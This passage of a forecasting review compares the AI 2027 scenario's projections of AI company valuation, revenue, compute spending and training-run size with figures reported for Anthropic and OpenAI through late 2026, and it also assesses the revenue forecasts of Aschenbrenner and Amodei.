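In the scenario, the leading company is worth $2.5 trillion by the end of 2026. That looked far off in February 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion.

Part of the lag arose because a private company's official valuation normally changes only when it raises money, so the figure can be months out of date if the company is growing quickly. In April 2026, people trading existing Anthropic shares valued the company at around $1 trillion, The Next Web reported. The scenario predicted that the leading company would be worth $1 trillion that month. Anthropic's official valuation reached $965 billion on 28 May, according to the research firm Sacra.

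Anthropic's shares began trading publicly on 19 November. The offer price of $83 valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*. The shares closed 17% higher on the first day, and Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Becomes World's 7th Most Valuable Company After IPO* put the value at $1.8 trillion, counting shares the company may still have to issue. On 4 December the shares were 45% above the offer price, Forlini reports, which makes the company worth about $2.2 trillion.

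This is about 12% below the scenario's $2.5 trillion, with almost four weeks of the year left. Steady growth from $1 trillion in mid-April to $2.5 trillion at the end of December would pass $2.2 trillion in late November, so the valuation is within a couple of weeks of the scenario's schedule. The share price would have to reach about $137 to hit the target. That could easily happen, or the gap could widen, because the price has been volatile. The shares rose about 24% in the two weeks after their first close. On the first day, they opened at $111.50 and then fell to about $99, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*.

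Valuation is roughly on the scenario's schedule while the run rate is six months ahead, because investors are paying less for each dollar of revenue than the scenario assumed. OpenBrain, the scenario's leading company, is worth about 45 times its run rate at the end of 2026. Anthropic is worth about 27 times its October run rate, and the multiple would be lower on a December figure if revenue has kept growing. Investors therefore seem to expect slower growth or lower profits from Anthropic than they would from OpenBrain, or to see more risk.

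### Was the revenue path implausible?

Soon after AI 2027 came out, *Comments on "AI 2027"* argued that the scenario's revenue path was implausible, mainly because it reached $140 billion in 2027, while OpenAI itself expected to pass $125 billion only in 2029. Companies seeking investment have little reason to be modest about their prospects, so a forecast that reaches that level about two years before the company's own needs a strong justification.

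The critic also objected to FutureSearch's estimates, which supported the path. FutureSearch had put OpenAI's paying subscribers at 27 million in April 2025, when the actual number was 20 million. FutureSearch also seemed to assume that OpenAI would dominate the market for agents as it did the chatbot market. The critic thought this unlikely, because OpenAI had no large technical lead and big companies buy software slowly, often for reasons other than quality.

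Dean replied that the forecast was for OpenBrain, whose revenue is roughly that of the highest-earning company among OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, so it could exceed OpenAI's own forecast if another company overtook OpenAI. Dean added that the forecast assumed the scenario's fast AI progress, and that $140 billion might even be conservative with that progress. Dean agreed that it was a poor median forecast, if that was all the critic meant.

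The critic replied that they would still disagree even if AI improved as fast as in the scenario, because turning better AI into revenue would take longer. A lead of three to nine months over rivals is often shorter than the time it takes to close a large corporate sale.

So far Dean has been right about the main point. Anthropic overtook OpenAI, and by October 2026 its run rate was already about two-thirds of the revenue OpenAI had hoped to earn in 2029. The evidence also goes against the argument about slow corporate buyers. Anthropic sells heavily to businesses, and its run rate more than tripled in the first three months of 2026, which the critic would consider too short a time to close many large sales. Anthropic did not need a monopoly either, since OpenAI was earning at a rate of about $50 billion a year at the same time.

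The critic was right about some things, though. OpenAI is behind Dean's path for 2026, so anyone who read the forecast as being about OpenAI had good reason to doubt it. The February grading also supported the critic's doubt that any company had a large technical lead.

The critic also calculated that, in the scenario, a single company would spend $183 billion on research and development in 2028, more than the $155 billion that venture capitalists invested in enterprise software worldwide in 2024. The critic argued that investors would not give that much to a company that had never made a profit, so OpenAI would have to cut its research or go bankrupt.

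Investors have put in more money than the critic expected. Anthropic raised $65 billion in its May 2026 funding round and over $107 billion around its stock market listing, including $26 billion from a private sale of shares to companies such as Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. The critic's comparison with venture capital left out public markets and the large technology companies, which have far more money. OpenAI's finances support the critic's argument better. According to press reports that Forlini cites, OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 and is struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering the amount and valuation it sought. But a source told Forlini that OpenAI still has $130 billion on its balance sheet, so it is not about to run out of money.

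### What 2027 must still deliver

The dispute was about revenue of $140 billion in 2027, and the evidence so far covers only earlier years. Anthropic could now reach that figure without tripling again. If its run rate is still $81 billion at the start of 2027, it would have to grow about 2.7x, to about $222 billion, by the end of the year. If it keeps growing at its August to October rate of 2.4x a year, it would start 2027 at about $94 billion and have to a little more than double, to about $199 billion.

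Anthropic would still have to add between $105 billion and $141 billion to its run rate in a year, compared with the $72 billion it added in the first ten months of 2026. FutureSearch's mark of $100 billion by mid-2027 would be much easier to reach, since it requires growth of less than 25% from the October figure.

In AI 2027, OpenBrain keeps more of its computing power for its own research, and the share that serves customers falls from 28% in 2026 to 13% in the last quarter of 2027. The total grows so quickly that the computing power serving customers still rises by about 60% between the two years. But revenue triples, so each unit of that computing power has to bring in nearly twice as much money. Anthropic cut prices on its new models in 2026, so to match that increase it would need more efficient models or customers who use AI for more valuable work.

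Dean expected remote workers to supply that value. But in the supplement, OpenBrain also delays releasing its best models in 2027 because they are so useful for its own research. It would therefore have to triple its revenue while selling weaker models.

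## Has computing spending followed the scenario too?

Spending on computing has kept pace with the predictions in *AI 2027* and has probably exceeded them in 2026, but training runs have been far smaller than predicted. In the scenario, OpenBrain uses 4×10^27 operations to train its model of early 2026. Anthropic trained most of the models it released that year with fewer than 10^26, less than a fortieth as many.

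### The scenario's computing bill

In Dean's supplement, OpenBrain's computing costs rise from $6 billion in 2024 to $16 billion in 2025, $40 billion in 2026 and $100 billion in 2027.

To get the growth rate, Dean started with the world's supply of AI computing power. A given area of chip would become 1.35 times as powerful each year, and manufacturers would produce 1.65 times as much of it, so supply would grow by about 2.25x a year. OpenBrain's share of that supply would grow by 1.5x a year, so its own computing power would grow by 3.4x. But a dollar would also buy about 1.4 times as much computing power each year, so OpenBrain's spending would grow by only 3.4 / 1.4, or 2.4x.

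Dean expected somewhat faster growth at first, and the yearly figures rise by 2.5x to 2.7x. They are only approximate, since another table in the supplement lists spending about a quarter lower, at $12.5 billion for 2025 and $30 billion for 2026.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic spent

OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, the same amount as in the scenario, according to media reports cited in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had computing power equivalent to 386,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million a year later. Growth at a steady rate between those figures gives an average of about 900,000 over 2025, close to the million Dean had assumed.

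OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, a quarter more than the scenario's $40 billion. This was a plan, but later reports make it believable. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year on revenue of about $35 billion, which implies total spending of around $80 billion.

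Anthropic spends less on computing than OpenAI, even though it now has more revenue. In 2025 it spent about $7 billion, just over 40% of what OpenAI spent. In the first nine months of 2026 it recorded $18.8 billion of computing and infrastructure costs, including $9.9 billion in the third quarter, according to Sacra. The total for 2026 will be about $29 billion if spending stays at the third-quarter level, or about $33 billion if it keeps growing at 4x a year.

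The 4x is Epoch AI's estimate of the trend. Its *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's computing bill at $433 million in 2023 and at an annual rate of close to $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. It puts the growth in OpenAI's computing spending at 3x a year. Both companies are therefore increasing their spending faster than OpenBrain does. Anthropic's bill has recently grown faster than its trend, nearly tripling between the first and third quarters of 2026.

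Some of that recent jump came from the high price of short-term contracts. These made up $5.0 billion, or about half, of the third-quarter bill, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic's computing power has therefore probably grown more slowly in 2026 than its spending.

### Revenue against computing costs

In the scenario, OpenBrain's revenue rises above its computing costs in 2026. The table gives costs in billions of dollars. The 2026 ratios are based on projected revenue of about $53 billion for Anthropic and $35 billion for OpenAI.

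| Measure | *AI 2027* | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing costs, 2025 | 16 | 16 | about 7 |
| Computing costs, 2026 | 40 | 50 (planned) | 29 to 33 (estimated) |
| Revenue per dollar of computing, 2025 | $0.88 | $0.82 | about $0.65 |
| Revenue per dollar of computing, 2026 | $1.13 | $0.70 | $1.60 to $1.80 |

Together, Anthropic and OpenAI have about $88 billion of revenue in 2026 and $79 billion to $83 billion of computing costs, or $1.06 to $1.11 of revenue per dollar of computing. That is almost the scenario's ratio for OpenBrain. Neither company looks much like OpenBrain on its own, because Anthropic is earning far more per dollar of computing and OpenAI is earning less per dollar than it did in 2025. Dean seems to have been about right on what the technology would earn relative to its cost, but Anthropic is getting most of the benefit.

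AI companies can take in more revenue than they spend on computing and still lose money, because they also pay for staff, sales and much else. Anthropic's operating losses were about $1.3 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so it is close to breaking even on this measure.

OpenAI is far from breaking even. It spent $34 billion in 2025, according to audited accounts seen by Zitron (*OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, 2026). Its revenue was $13.07 billion, which left an operating loss of about $21 billion (TechSpot, *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, 2026). Zitron gives a total loss of about $38.5 billion, so roughly $17.5 billion must have come from outside the company's operations. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, OpenAI's operating loss was $13.5 billion, nearly two-thirds of the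 figure for all of 2025.

OpenAI expects to burn about $45 billion in cash in 2026, roughly 80% more than its earlier forecast of about $25 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). So OpenAI has matched the scenario's spending mostly with investors' money, while Anthropic has come much closer to covering its costs with revenue.

### Worldwide spending on data centres

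Dean projected that the world would spend $400 billion on AI data centres in 2025, $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. Most of the actual money comes from the "hyperscalers", the large technology companies that build data centres for themselves and for cloud customers. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026) put their expected capital spending for 2026 at nearly $700 billion. Epoch AI found that this spending had grown by a fairly steady 70% a year, which implies about $410 billion in 2025.

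Both figures are slightly above Dean's, but they don't measure quite the same thing. The hyperscalers' budgets include some spending unrelated to AI and leave out smaller cloud companies and most of the rest of the world. In May, Epoch AI made a broader estimate that all capital spending on AI would approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026. If spending reaches that rate around the end of the year, it will be about six months ahead of the scenario, because the scenario's total of $1 trillion for 2027 corresponds to that rate in mid-2027.

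The supply of chips has also grown at least as fast as Dean expected. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, of which perhaps 16 million were running. Dean had projected 18 million. Computing capacity has since grown 2.6x in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, compared with 2.25x in the scenario.

### Much smaller training runs

OpenBrain trains a model called Agent-0 with 10^27 operations by May 2025, then Agent-1 with 4×10^27 by February 2026. Its next model, Agent-2, takes 2×10^28, about a thousand times Dean's figure for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

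Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That limit is less than five times Dean's figure for GPT-4. The forum user backslashN (2026), citing a clarification posted on Twitter, reports in *backslashN's Shortform* that it includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and a grader rewards its successes.

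The word "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the size of training runs, made this point in reply to backslashN and used a guess of 3×10^26 for the first version of Fable 5. That is only about a thirteenth of the figure for Agent-1. Nesov also guesses that Anthropic's next and larger model, whose training the company has voluntarily delayed to January 2027, will take about 1.5×10^27. In the scenario, OpenBrain passes that level almost a year earlier.

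Kaplan's figure covers only Anthropic. OpenAI has had more computing power and may have trained larger models. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the ability of OpenAI's models to predict text has improved four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Larger training runs could explain the faster improvement, but so could better methods.

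### Where did the computing power go?

Anthropic had enough chips for a bigger run. Epoch AI's central estimate is that it had the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and Dean assumes that companies achieve 30% of that in practice. At that rate, Anthropic's chips could perform 10^26 operations in a little over three days. Training ten models that each required 10^26 operations would take about a month.

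Dean expected the leading company to use 40% of its computing power for training runs in 2025 and 2026. For Agent-1, this meant about 650,000 H100-equivalents running for eight months. Dean expected about 30% to go to serving customers and only 5% or 6% to research experiments.

In reality, customers and experiments seem to have taken much more than in the scenario. About half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025 went to serving users and half to research and development, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also found that most of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs, and that other companies show the same pattern. In the scenario, experiments only become one of the largest uses in late 2027, when AI systems are doing much of the research.

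### What does it mean that the revenue came anyway?

Models may have reached roughly the predicted level with far less training, or customers may be paying for weaker AI than the scenario described. The first explanation is more likely, because graders at the AI Futures Project judged the scenario's early 2026 section on coding to be very accurate, and coding has brought Anthropic much of its growth. If the second were true, revenue would be a poor guide to how close AGI is, because it would mostly show that a modest technology sells well.

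Kaplan attributes this to algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get more ability from the same number of operations. The usual estimates of its speed are too low to explain the gap. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three, which imply that the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls by roughly 3x to 4x a year. At those rates, a fortyfold saving takes 2.7 to 3.4 years of progress, on top of any the scenario already assumed.

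The estimates may be wrong. Kaplan says outsiders have usually overestimated how much computing power went into Claude models. Researchers measure algorithmic progress by comparing a model's performance with the computing power used to train it, so if they overestimated the computing power used for recent models, they would have underestimated how much the methods had improved.

Reinforcement learning is part of the explanation. Three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, predicted text almost equally well after their first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of overall ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than the company's reasoning model o3, but scored 137 to o3's 149. Radar Digital notes that the companies' results aren't strictly comparable, because the companies used different data and test settings.

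All this makes short timelines somewhat more plausible. In the scenario, OpenBrain had already used up the gains from very large training runs by early 2026. Anthropic mostly hasn't tried such runs, and it could now afford ones dozens of times larger than those behind most of its 2026 models. If larger runs still help as much as they used to, any company willing to pay for them could get a large improvement.

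One reason for caution is that Anthropic could have done a much larger training run before 2026 but chose to use its chips in other ways. Larger models cost more to serve, and the company may have expected a better return from experiments and paying customers. AI companies may also know from smaller tests that a run of 4×10^27 operations would achieve too little for its price.

The finding also changes the account of how revenue could lead to AGI. So far, revenue has mostly paid for serving customers and for experiments that find better methods, rather than for the ever larger training runs that the simplest account assumes. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so the money matters, but the size of the largest training run is a poor measure of what revenue buys.

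### Growing by taking a larger share

OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. The world's supply tripled in 2025, so OpenAI's share of it grew that year. In the scenario, a growing share accounts for about a third of the growth at OpenBrain, the leading company, which goes from about 5% of the world's supply to between 15% and 20% by the end of 2027.

At the end of 2025, the leading AI companies still had plenty of room to increase their share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the chips then working. Even with xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta included, the total was probably under half. Much of the rest ran other companies' models or systems such as those that choose posts and advertisements on social media.

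In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre that its competitor xAI had built for its own models, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. That is about twice Anthropic's total computing bill for 2025.

Epoch AI uses a simple example to show how long this can last. If the two companies start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple theirs each year while the total triples, their share grows by a third each year, doubling in two and a half years and reaching about 80% within five. If several other companies are growing as quickly, the spare capacity runs out sooner.

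After that, the leading companies can grow only as fast as the world's supply. For them to keep quadrupling their computing power, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, even after allowing for cheaper chips. Spending would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to over $2 trillion in 2028 and $4 trillion in 2029. The current rate of nearly $1 trillion is already almost 1% of the world's economic output, so Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

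Chip supply, as well as money, would be a difficulty. Dean expected limits on silicon wafer production to slow the yearly growth in chip output from 1.65x to around 1.25x after 2027.

Epoch AI doesn't predict that progress would stop if spending stayed flat. The stock of chips would still grow for some years, new chips would be better, and researchers could keep improving their methods. Given how much Anthropic achieved with small training runs, the potential for better methods deserves more weight now than it did in May. Still, if AGI depends on rapid growth in computing power, the years up to about 2030 are the most likely time for it to arrive, and each year of delay after that would make a much longer wait more plausible.

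### Can the companies raise the money?

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so someone else has to pay for the hardware first. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examined how this worked for Anthropic. In November 2025, when its revenue run rate was below $9 billion, the company announced a $50 billion data centre programme in the United States. By August 2026, outside investors had committed to lend nearly all of that amount.

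The largest loan, of $34.5 billion, pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips. A company created for the purpose borrows the money, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover some of their money by selling the equipment. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has promised to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt.

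The remaining $4.5 billion has no such promise, and its lenders are repaid last. They charge 8.5% interest, while the largest group of protected lenders charges 5.75%. So some investors were willing to take a risk on Anthropic directly without asking for an extreme rate.

Another $15.2 billion in loans pays for five data centres to house the chips. Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent the buildings and supply them to Anthropic, and Google has agreed to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack fails to pay its rent.

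Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing power at the leading companies. The case supports this for sums of around $50 billion, especially because lenders agreed to much of the debt before Anthropic's revenue grew rapidly. But only 9% of the money came without a promise from Broadcom or Google, so lenders were mostly relying on two large, profitable companies, which can't guarantee unlimited amounts.

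Anthropic's commitments have since grown much larger. By early November 2026 it had signed contracts worth about $895 billion, almost all for computing and infrastructure. Rijo reports that the payments stretch over about two decades, which would average $45 billion a year, only slightly above the current rate of spending. Nolan reports that the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before its stock market listing. It should be able to pay for the next year or two, but the later payments depend on it sustaining its revenue.

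The Information has described capital, rather than chips, as the main bottleneck for the industry as a whole. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimates that a gigawatt of data centre capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, and McKinsey projects that demand could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030. Together, these figures imply investment of around $7 trillion. An industry-wide shortage of capital is compatible with Epoch AI's conclusion, which concerns the near term and the companies with the fastest-growing revenue.

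OpenAI is already having more trouble raising money than Anthropic, whose quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in a year while OpenAI's nearly tripled. OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive, and it has had to give investors more time to join its $20 billion funding round, Dina reports. It also expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027.

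## Did insiders who forecast $100 billion of AI revenue by 2026 get it right?

Insiders were roughly right about how fast AI revenue would grow, but the best-known forecast named the wrong companies. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thought a company like Google or Microsoft could plausibly reach an AI revenue run rate of $100 billion by around mid-2026. The available figures suggest that no such company did. But OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined run rate above $100 billion by August 2026, and Anthropic alone could pass $100 billion around the end of the year.

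### Aschenbrenner's extrapolation

Aschenbrenner made the forecast in *Situational Awareness*, his essay predicting AGI by 2027. In the chapter *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he considers when a big technology company will reach a $100 billion revenue run rate from AI products and paid developer access to models.

Press reports had put OpenAI's run rate at $1 billion in August 2023 and $2 billion in February 2024, a doubling in six months. Aschenbrenner expected about $10 billion by late 2024 or early 2025 if the trend held. He then extrapolated, "very naively" in his words, to $100 billion in mid-2026.

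Those dates are earlier than the trend implies. Going from $2 billion to $100 billion is a 50-fold rise, which takes log₂(50) = 5.6 doublings, or 34 months at one doubling every six months. Starting from February 2024, the run rate would therefore reach $64 billion in August 2026 and $100 billion in December 2026, so rounding made Aschenbrenner's date about half a year too early.

The table compares the strict trend, starting in mid-February 2024, with the run rate of whichever lab was ahead. Figures are in billions of dollars.

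| Date | Doubling every six months | Leading lab |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 6.7 | 5.5 (OpenAI) |
| August 2025 | 16 | 13 (OpenAI) |
| End of 2025 | 27 | about 20 (OpenAI) |
| End of March to early April 2026 | 38 | 30 (Anthropic) |
| End of July to August 2026 | 60 to 64 | 65 (Anthropic) |
| End of October 2026 | 85 | 81 (Anthropic) |

The leading lab's revenue was below the trend until Anthropic's surge in 2026 closed the gap. OpenAI, the company whose revenue Aschenbrenner extrapolated, was at a little over $40 billion in August 2026, about a third below the trend. It was also late to the essay's first mark of $10 billion. If its revenue grew steadily between the figures reported for the end of 2024 and August 2025, it reached that mark in about June 2025.

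Aschenbrenner wrote in a footnote that revenue might start slowly if companies struggled to fit early models into their work, then jump once AI agents became as easy to take on as a new colleague. This fairly describes what happened when coding agents improved around the end of 2025.

### Did any large technology company get there?

The easiest test uses Exponential View's June 2026 estimate of around $175 billion a year in AI revenue for the whole industry. OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for about half, which left less than $90 billion for all other companies combined, including Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta. By this estimate, none of the others could have reached $100 billion.

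A technology company's own count of AI revenue could be higher, because it would include money that AI labs pay for computing. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI was $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total. OpenAI's revenue from its own customers was also about $10 billion that quarter. Adding the two gives about $20 billion of "AI revenue", although OpenAI's customers paid only half of that.

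Some of this is the same money counted twice. A subscriber pays OpenAI, OpenAI pays Microsoft for the servers, and both companies record revenue. The rest comes from investors, including Microsoft. OpenAI could pay Microsoft as much as it earned and still cover its other costs only because investors were funding its losses.

Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including its share of OpenAI's revenue (Prior, 2026, *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*). OpenAI supplied about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue, according to an analysis described by Corden (2026) in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*. That would put Microsoft's total AI revenue at about $34 billion for the year. If the share was still 70% in the third quarter, Microsoft's AI revenue had risen to about $57 billion annualized, with only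 $17 billion of that coming from other sources.

These estimates depend on a rough percentage, but the error would have to be very large for the forecast to be right. Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, had revenue of $33.2 billion in the third quarter (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*). That is $133 billion annualized, including ordinary cloud services. An AI run rate of $100 billion would equal three-quarters of that total.

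Aschenbrenner had suggested one way for Microsoft to reach $100 billion in AI revenue. Office had around 350 million paid subscribers, and if a third of them paid $100 a month for an AI add-on, Microsoft would earn $140 billion a year. Huamani (2026) reported in *Microsoft beats Wall Street expectations with $90B in revenue* that Microsoft's Copilot assistant for Microsoft 365 had just over 30 million paid seats in July 2026, about a quarter of the number in Aschenbrenner's example. Even at a generous $100 a month each, those seats would bring in only about $36 billion a year.

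Amazon is also unlikely to have reached $100 billion. The run rate of its cloud business, AWS, was $184 billion in the third quarter, 39% higher than a year before, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026). Even if all of that increase of about $52 billion came from AI, AWS would have needed to start with $48 billion of AI revenue to reach $100 billion, which is more than a third of its sales a year earlier. 鲍 (2026) reported in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* that executives described Bedrock, through which AWS customers use Claude and other models, only as a service worth several billion dollars.

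Double counting affects Amazon as well, because Anthropic counts the full value of its sales through AWS as revenue, including the part that goes to Amazon. That part, paid as commission or as rent for the chips that run Claude, can appear again in AWS's revenue.

Google and Meta use AI to choose which advertisements people see. Aschenbrenner can't have meant to count all that advertising as AI revenue, because by that measure both companies had already passed $100 billion when he published the essay. By a narrower definition, Google and Meta also fall short of $100 billion, unless the industry estimate is badly wrong.

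*How did Leopold do* (2026), a review of the predictions in Aschenbrenner's essay done mostly by Claude in March, called revenue his "clearest miss" and gave $60 billion as the best figure so far. No AI lab had a run rate that high in March, when OpenAI and Anthropic had about $55 billion combined. One reader commented that being off by less than a factor of two was not so bad with months still to go. By August the two labs had nearly doubled their combined run rate, but the forecast about big technology companies still failed.

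### Amodei and tenfold growth

In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and had risen by another few billion dollars in January. He said growth couldn't continue at that rate forever and guessed that it would slow somewhat during 2026.

Growth has slowed, but so late that Anthropic's run rate may still grow tenfold again in 2026. It started the year at $9 billion, so it would need to reach $90 billion by the end of December, and it will if it keeps growing at its August to October rate. In the interview, Amodei gave $100 billion as the result of another tenfold year, and treated it as something Anthropic shouldn't count on.

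Patel asked why Anthropic was not buying far more computing power if AI was about to become so valuable. Amodei answered that a company has to order data centres a year or two before it uses them, so early in 2026 Anthropic was deciding how much computing power to have in 2027. If revenue kept growing tenfold, it would reach $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, and the company could in principle commit to $1 trillion a year of computing.

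But if growth were 5x instead, revenue would go from $10 billion to $50 billion and then to $250 billion, and Anthropic would owe four times what it earned. Amodei said that even $800 billion of revenue would leave the company bankrupt. Ordering too little is much less dangerous, because the company only loses potential sales. Anthropic therefore bought enough to support revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars, which Amodei acknowledged would not cover the full tenfold growth.

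Both halves of this argument have held up. Anthropic did run short of computing power in 2026 and had to rent more on expensive short-term contracts. But growth of 2.4x a year would bring its revenue run rate to only about $225 billion by the end of 2027, so a company that had committed to $1 trillion a year of computing would be in serious financial trouble.

Amodei also explains why AI companies can swing between profit and loss. In his simplified example, a company spends $100 billion on computing and uses half of it to serve customers, who pay $150 billion. The other half goes to research, and the company makes a $50 billion profit. Profits rise if demand is higher than expected, because less computing power is left for research, but the company may lose money if demand is lower and more of the computing power goes to research. Anthropic's operating profit in the second quarter of 2026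 fits this pattern, since it came right after a surge in demand.

### Trillions before 2030

Amodei also said he found it hard to see how there would not be trillions of dollars in revenue before 2030, apparently meaning for the whole industry. He based this partly on his forecast of a roughly even chance that a "country of geniuses in a data center" would arrive within one to three years. He uses that phrase for AI that matches Nobel Prize winners and runs in many copies.

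In his slowest plausible path, that AI arrived in 2028, with revenue in the low hundreds of billions of dollars, and revenue took two more years to reach the trillions. Exponential View estimates that the industry's revenue was already close to $200 billion a year in August 2026. It would have to double every year to reach $2 trillion by the end of 2029. For OpenAI and Anthropic to reach that level on their own, their combined revenue would have to grow about 2.4x a year from its October total. Both rates are well below the labs' growth since 2024, but the companies would have to sustain them at a much larger size.

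Patel objected that Anthropic's caution would suit someone who thought trillions in revenue were ten years away. An actual country of geniuses would be worth almost any amount of computing power, and if businesses were slow to hire the geniuses, they could start their own companies. Patel also doubted that slow adoption explained much, since firms pay people more than $50 trillion a year in wages even though hiring a person is harder than giving an AI access to the company's files.

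Amodei replied that he was confident about the technology but less sure how soon it would bring in revenue. He said it might take one or two years after such AI existed, or five at most. To adopt even a coding agent, which an individual can start using immediately, a large company has to get legal and security approval, persuade several layers of management and organize a rollout to thousands of developers.

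Amodei's reply is reasonable. Someone who gives even odds to an event within a few years shouldn't stake a company on it, particularly when a one-year delay would be fatal. Anthropic's limited purchases show that he was unwilling to rely on the fastest version of his forecast, but they are not good evidence that he privately expects AGI to take much longer.

### What outsiders expected

A survey of forecasters outside the labs ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents, according to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025). It asked for the combined run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The median answer was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

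Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that half of the forecasters expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecasts for AI test scores were mostly good. For example, they predicted 40% on a hard mathematics benchmark, and the result was 40.7%. Their revenue forecasts were less accurate.

About half of the error came from an outdated starting figure. The survey listed the current run rate as $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's figure for August 2024, but the true total was about $6.4 billion by the end of the year. The median forecast implied 3.4x growth from the listed figure. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, still well short of the actual result, because revenue grew 4.8x.

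Some respondents may have thought the question was about revenue over the whole year, which would be lower than annualized revenue. Epoch AI doubts this explains much. Of the 33 people who gave reasons for their revenue forecasts, nine clearly referred to annualized revenue and only two to the full year.

### Knowledge or optimism?

Aschenbrenner could have succeeded with public information alone. The press had reported OpenAI's doubling, and anyone could have applied it to the survey question. If the $4.7 billion is treated as an August 2024 figure, doubling every six months gives $29.8 billion at the end of 2025, which is almost exactly right. Many respondents assumed growth of 2x or 3x a year, but Aschenbrenner was willing to believe that the faster growth would continue.

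He had some reasons for that belief, including the expectation that agents would be much easier to sell than chatbots. He also wasn't optimistic about every number, since his rough estimate of worldwide AI investment in 2026 was $500 billion, while the hyperscalers alone were expecting to spend nearly $700 billion. Still, two reports of OpenAI's revenue were weak evidence for a forecast two years ahead. OpenAI's growth did slow, and the trend held only because Anthropic grew much faster. Without Anthropic, the leading lab would have had a run rate of about $50 billion at the end of October, compared with the $85 billion needed to stay on trend.

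Amodei had private knowledge, since he could see Anthropic's sales every day, but he also had a commercial interest in sounding optimistic. His forecast for 2026 is still more credible than a sales pitch, because it was, if anything, too cautious, and Anthropic's purchases of computing power were consistent with it.

Insiders have been less reliable when they generalize from their own companies. In 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In the interview, he said this had come true at Anthropic and among many of its customers, which is a narrower claim than his prediction. OpenAI's leaders were also too optimistic about the company's sales. Its run rate in November 2026 was a fifth below its target.

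The record is too short to show that insiders forecast revenue better in general. Aschenbrenner's trend and Amodei's tenfold curve both turned out right because of the same event, Anthropic's surge in the first half of 2026, so they are closer to one success than two.

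## What did the labs tell investors, and did they deliver it?

OpenAI and Anthropic have so far brought in about as much revenue as they told investors to expect, or more. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was 15% above its optimistic case, and OpenAI's 2026 revenue should be about a fifth above what it projected in early 2025. But OpenAI has missed several internal targets, and it badly underestimated how much cash it would burn.

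### OpenAI's projections

OpenAI shares its projections privately, so the figures come from journalists who saw documents or spoke to people who had. The table shows calendar-year revenue in billions of dollars. A dash means no figure was found.

| Projection made | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
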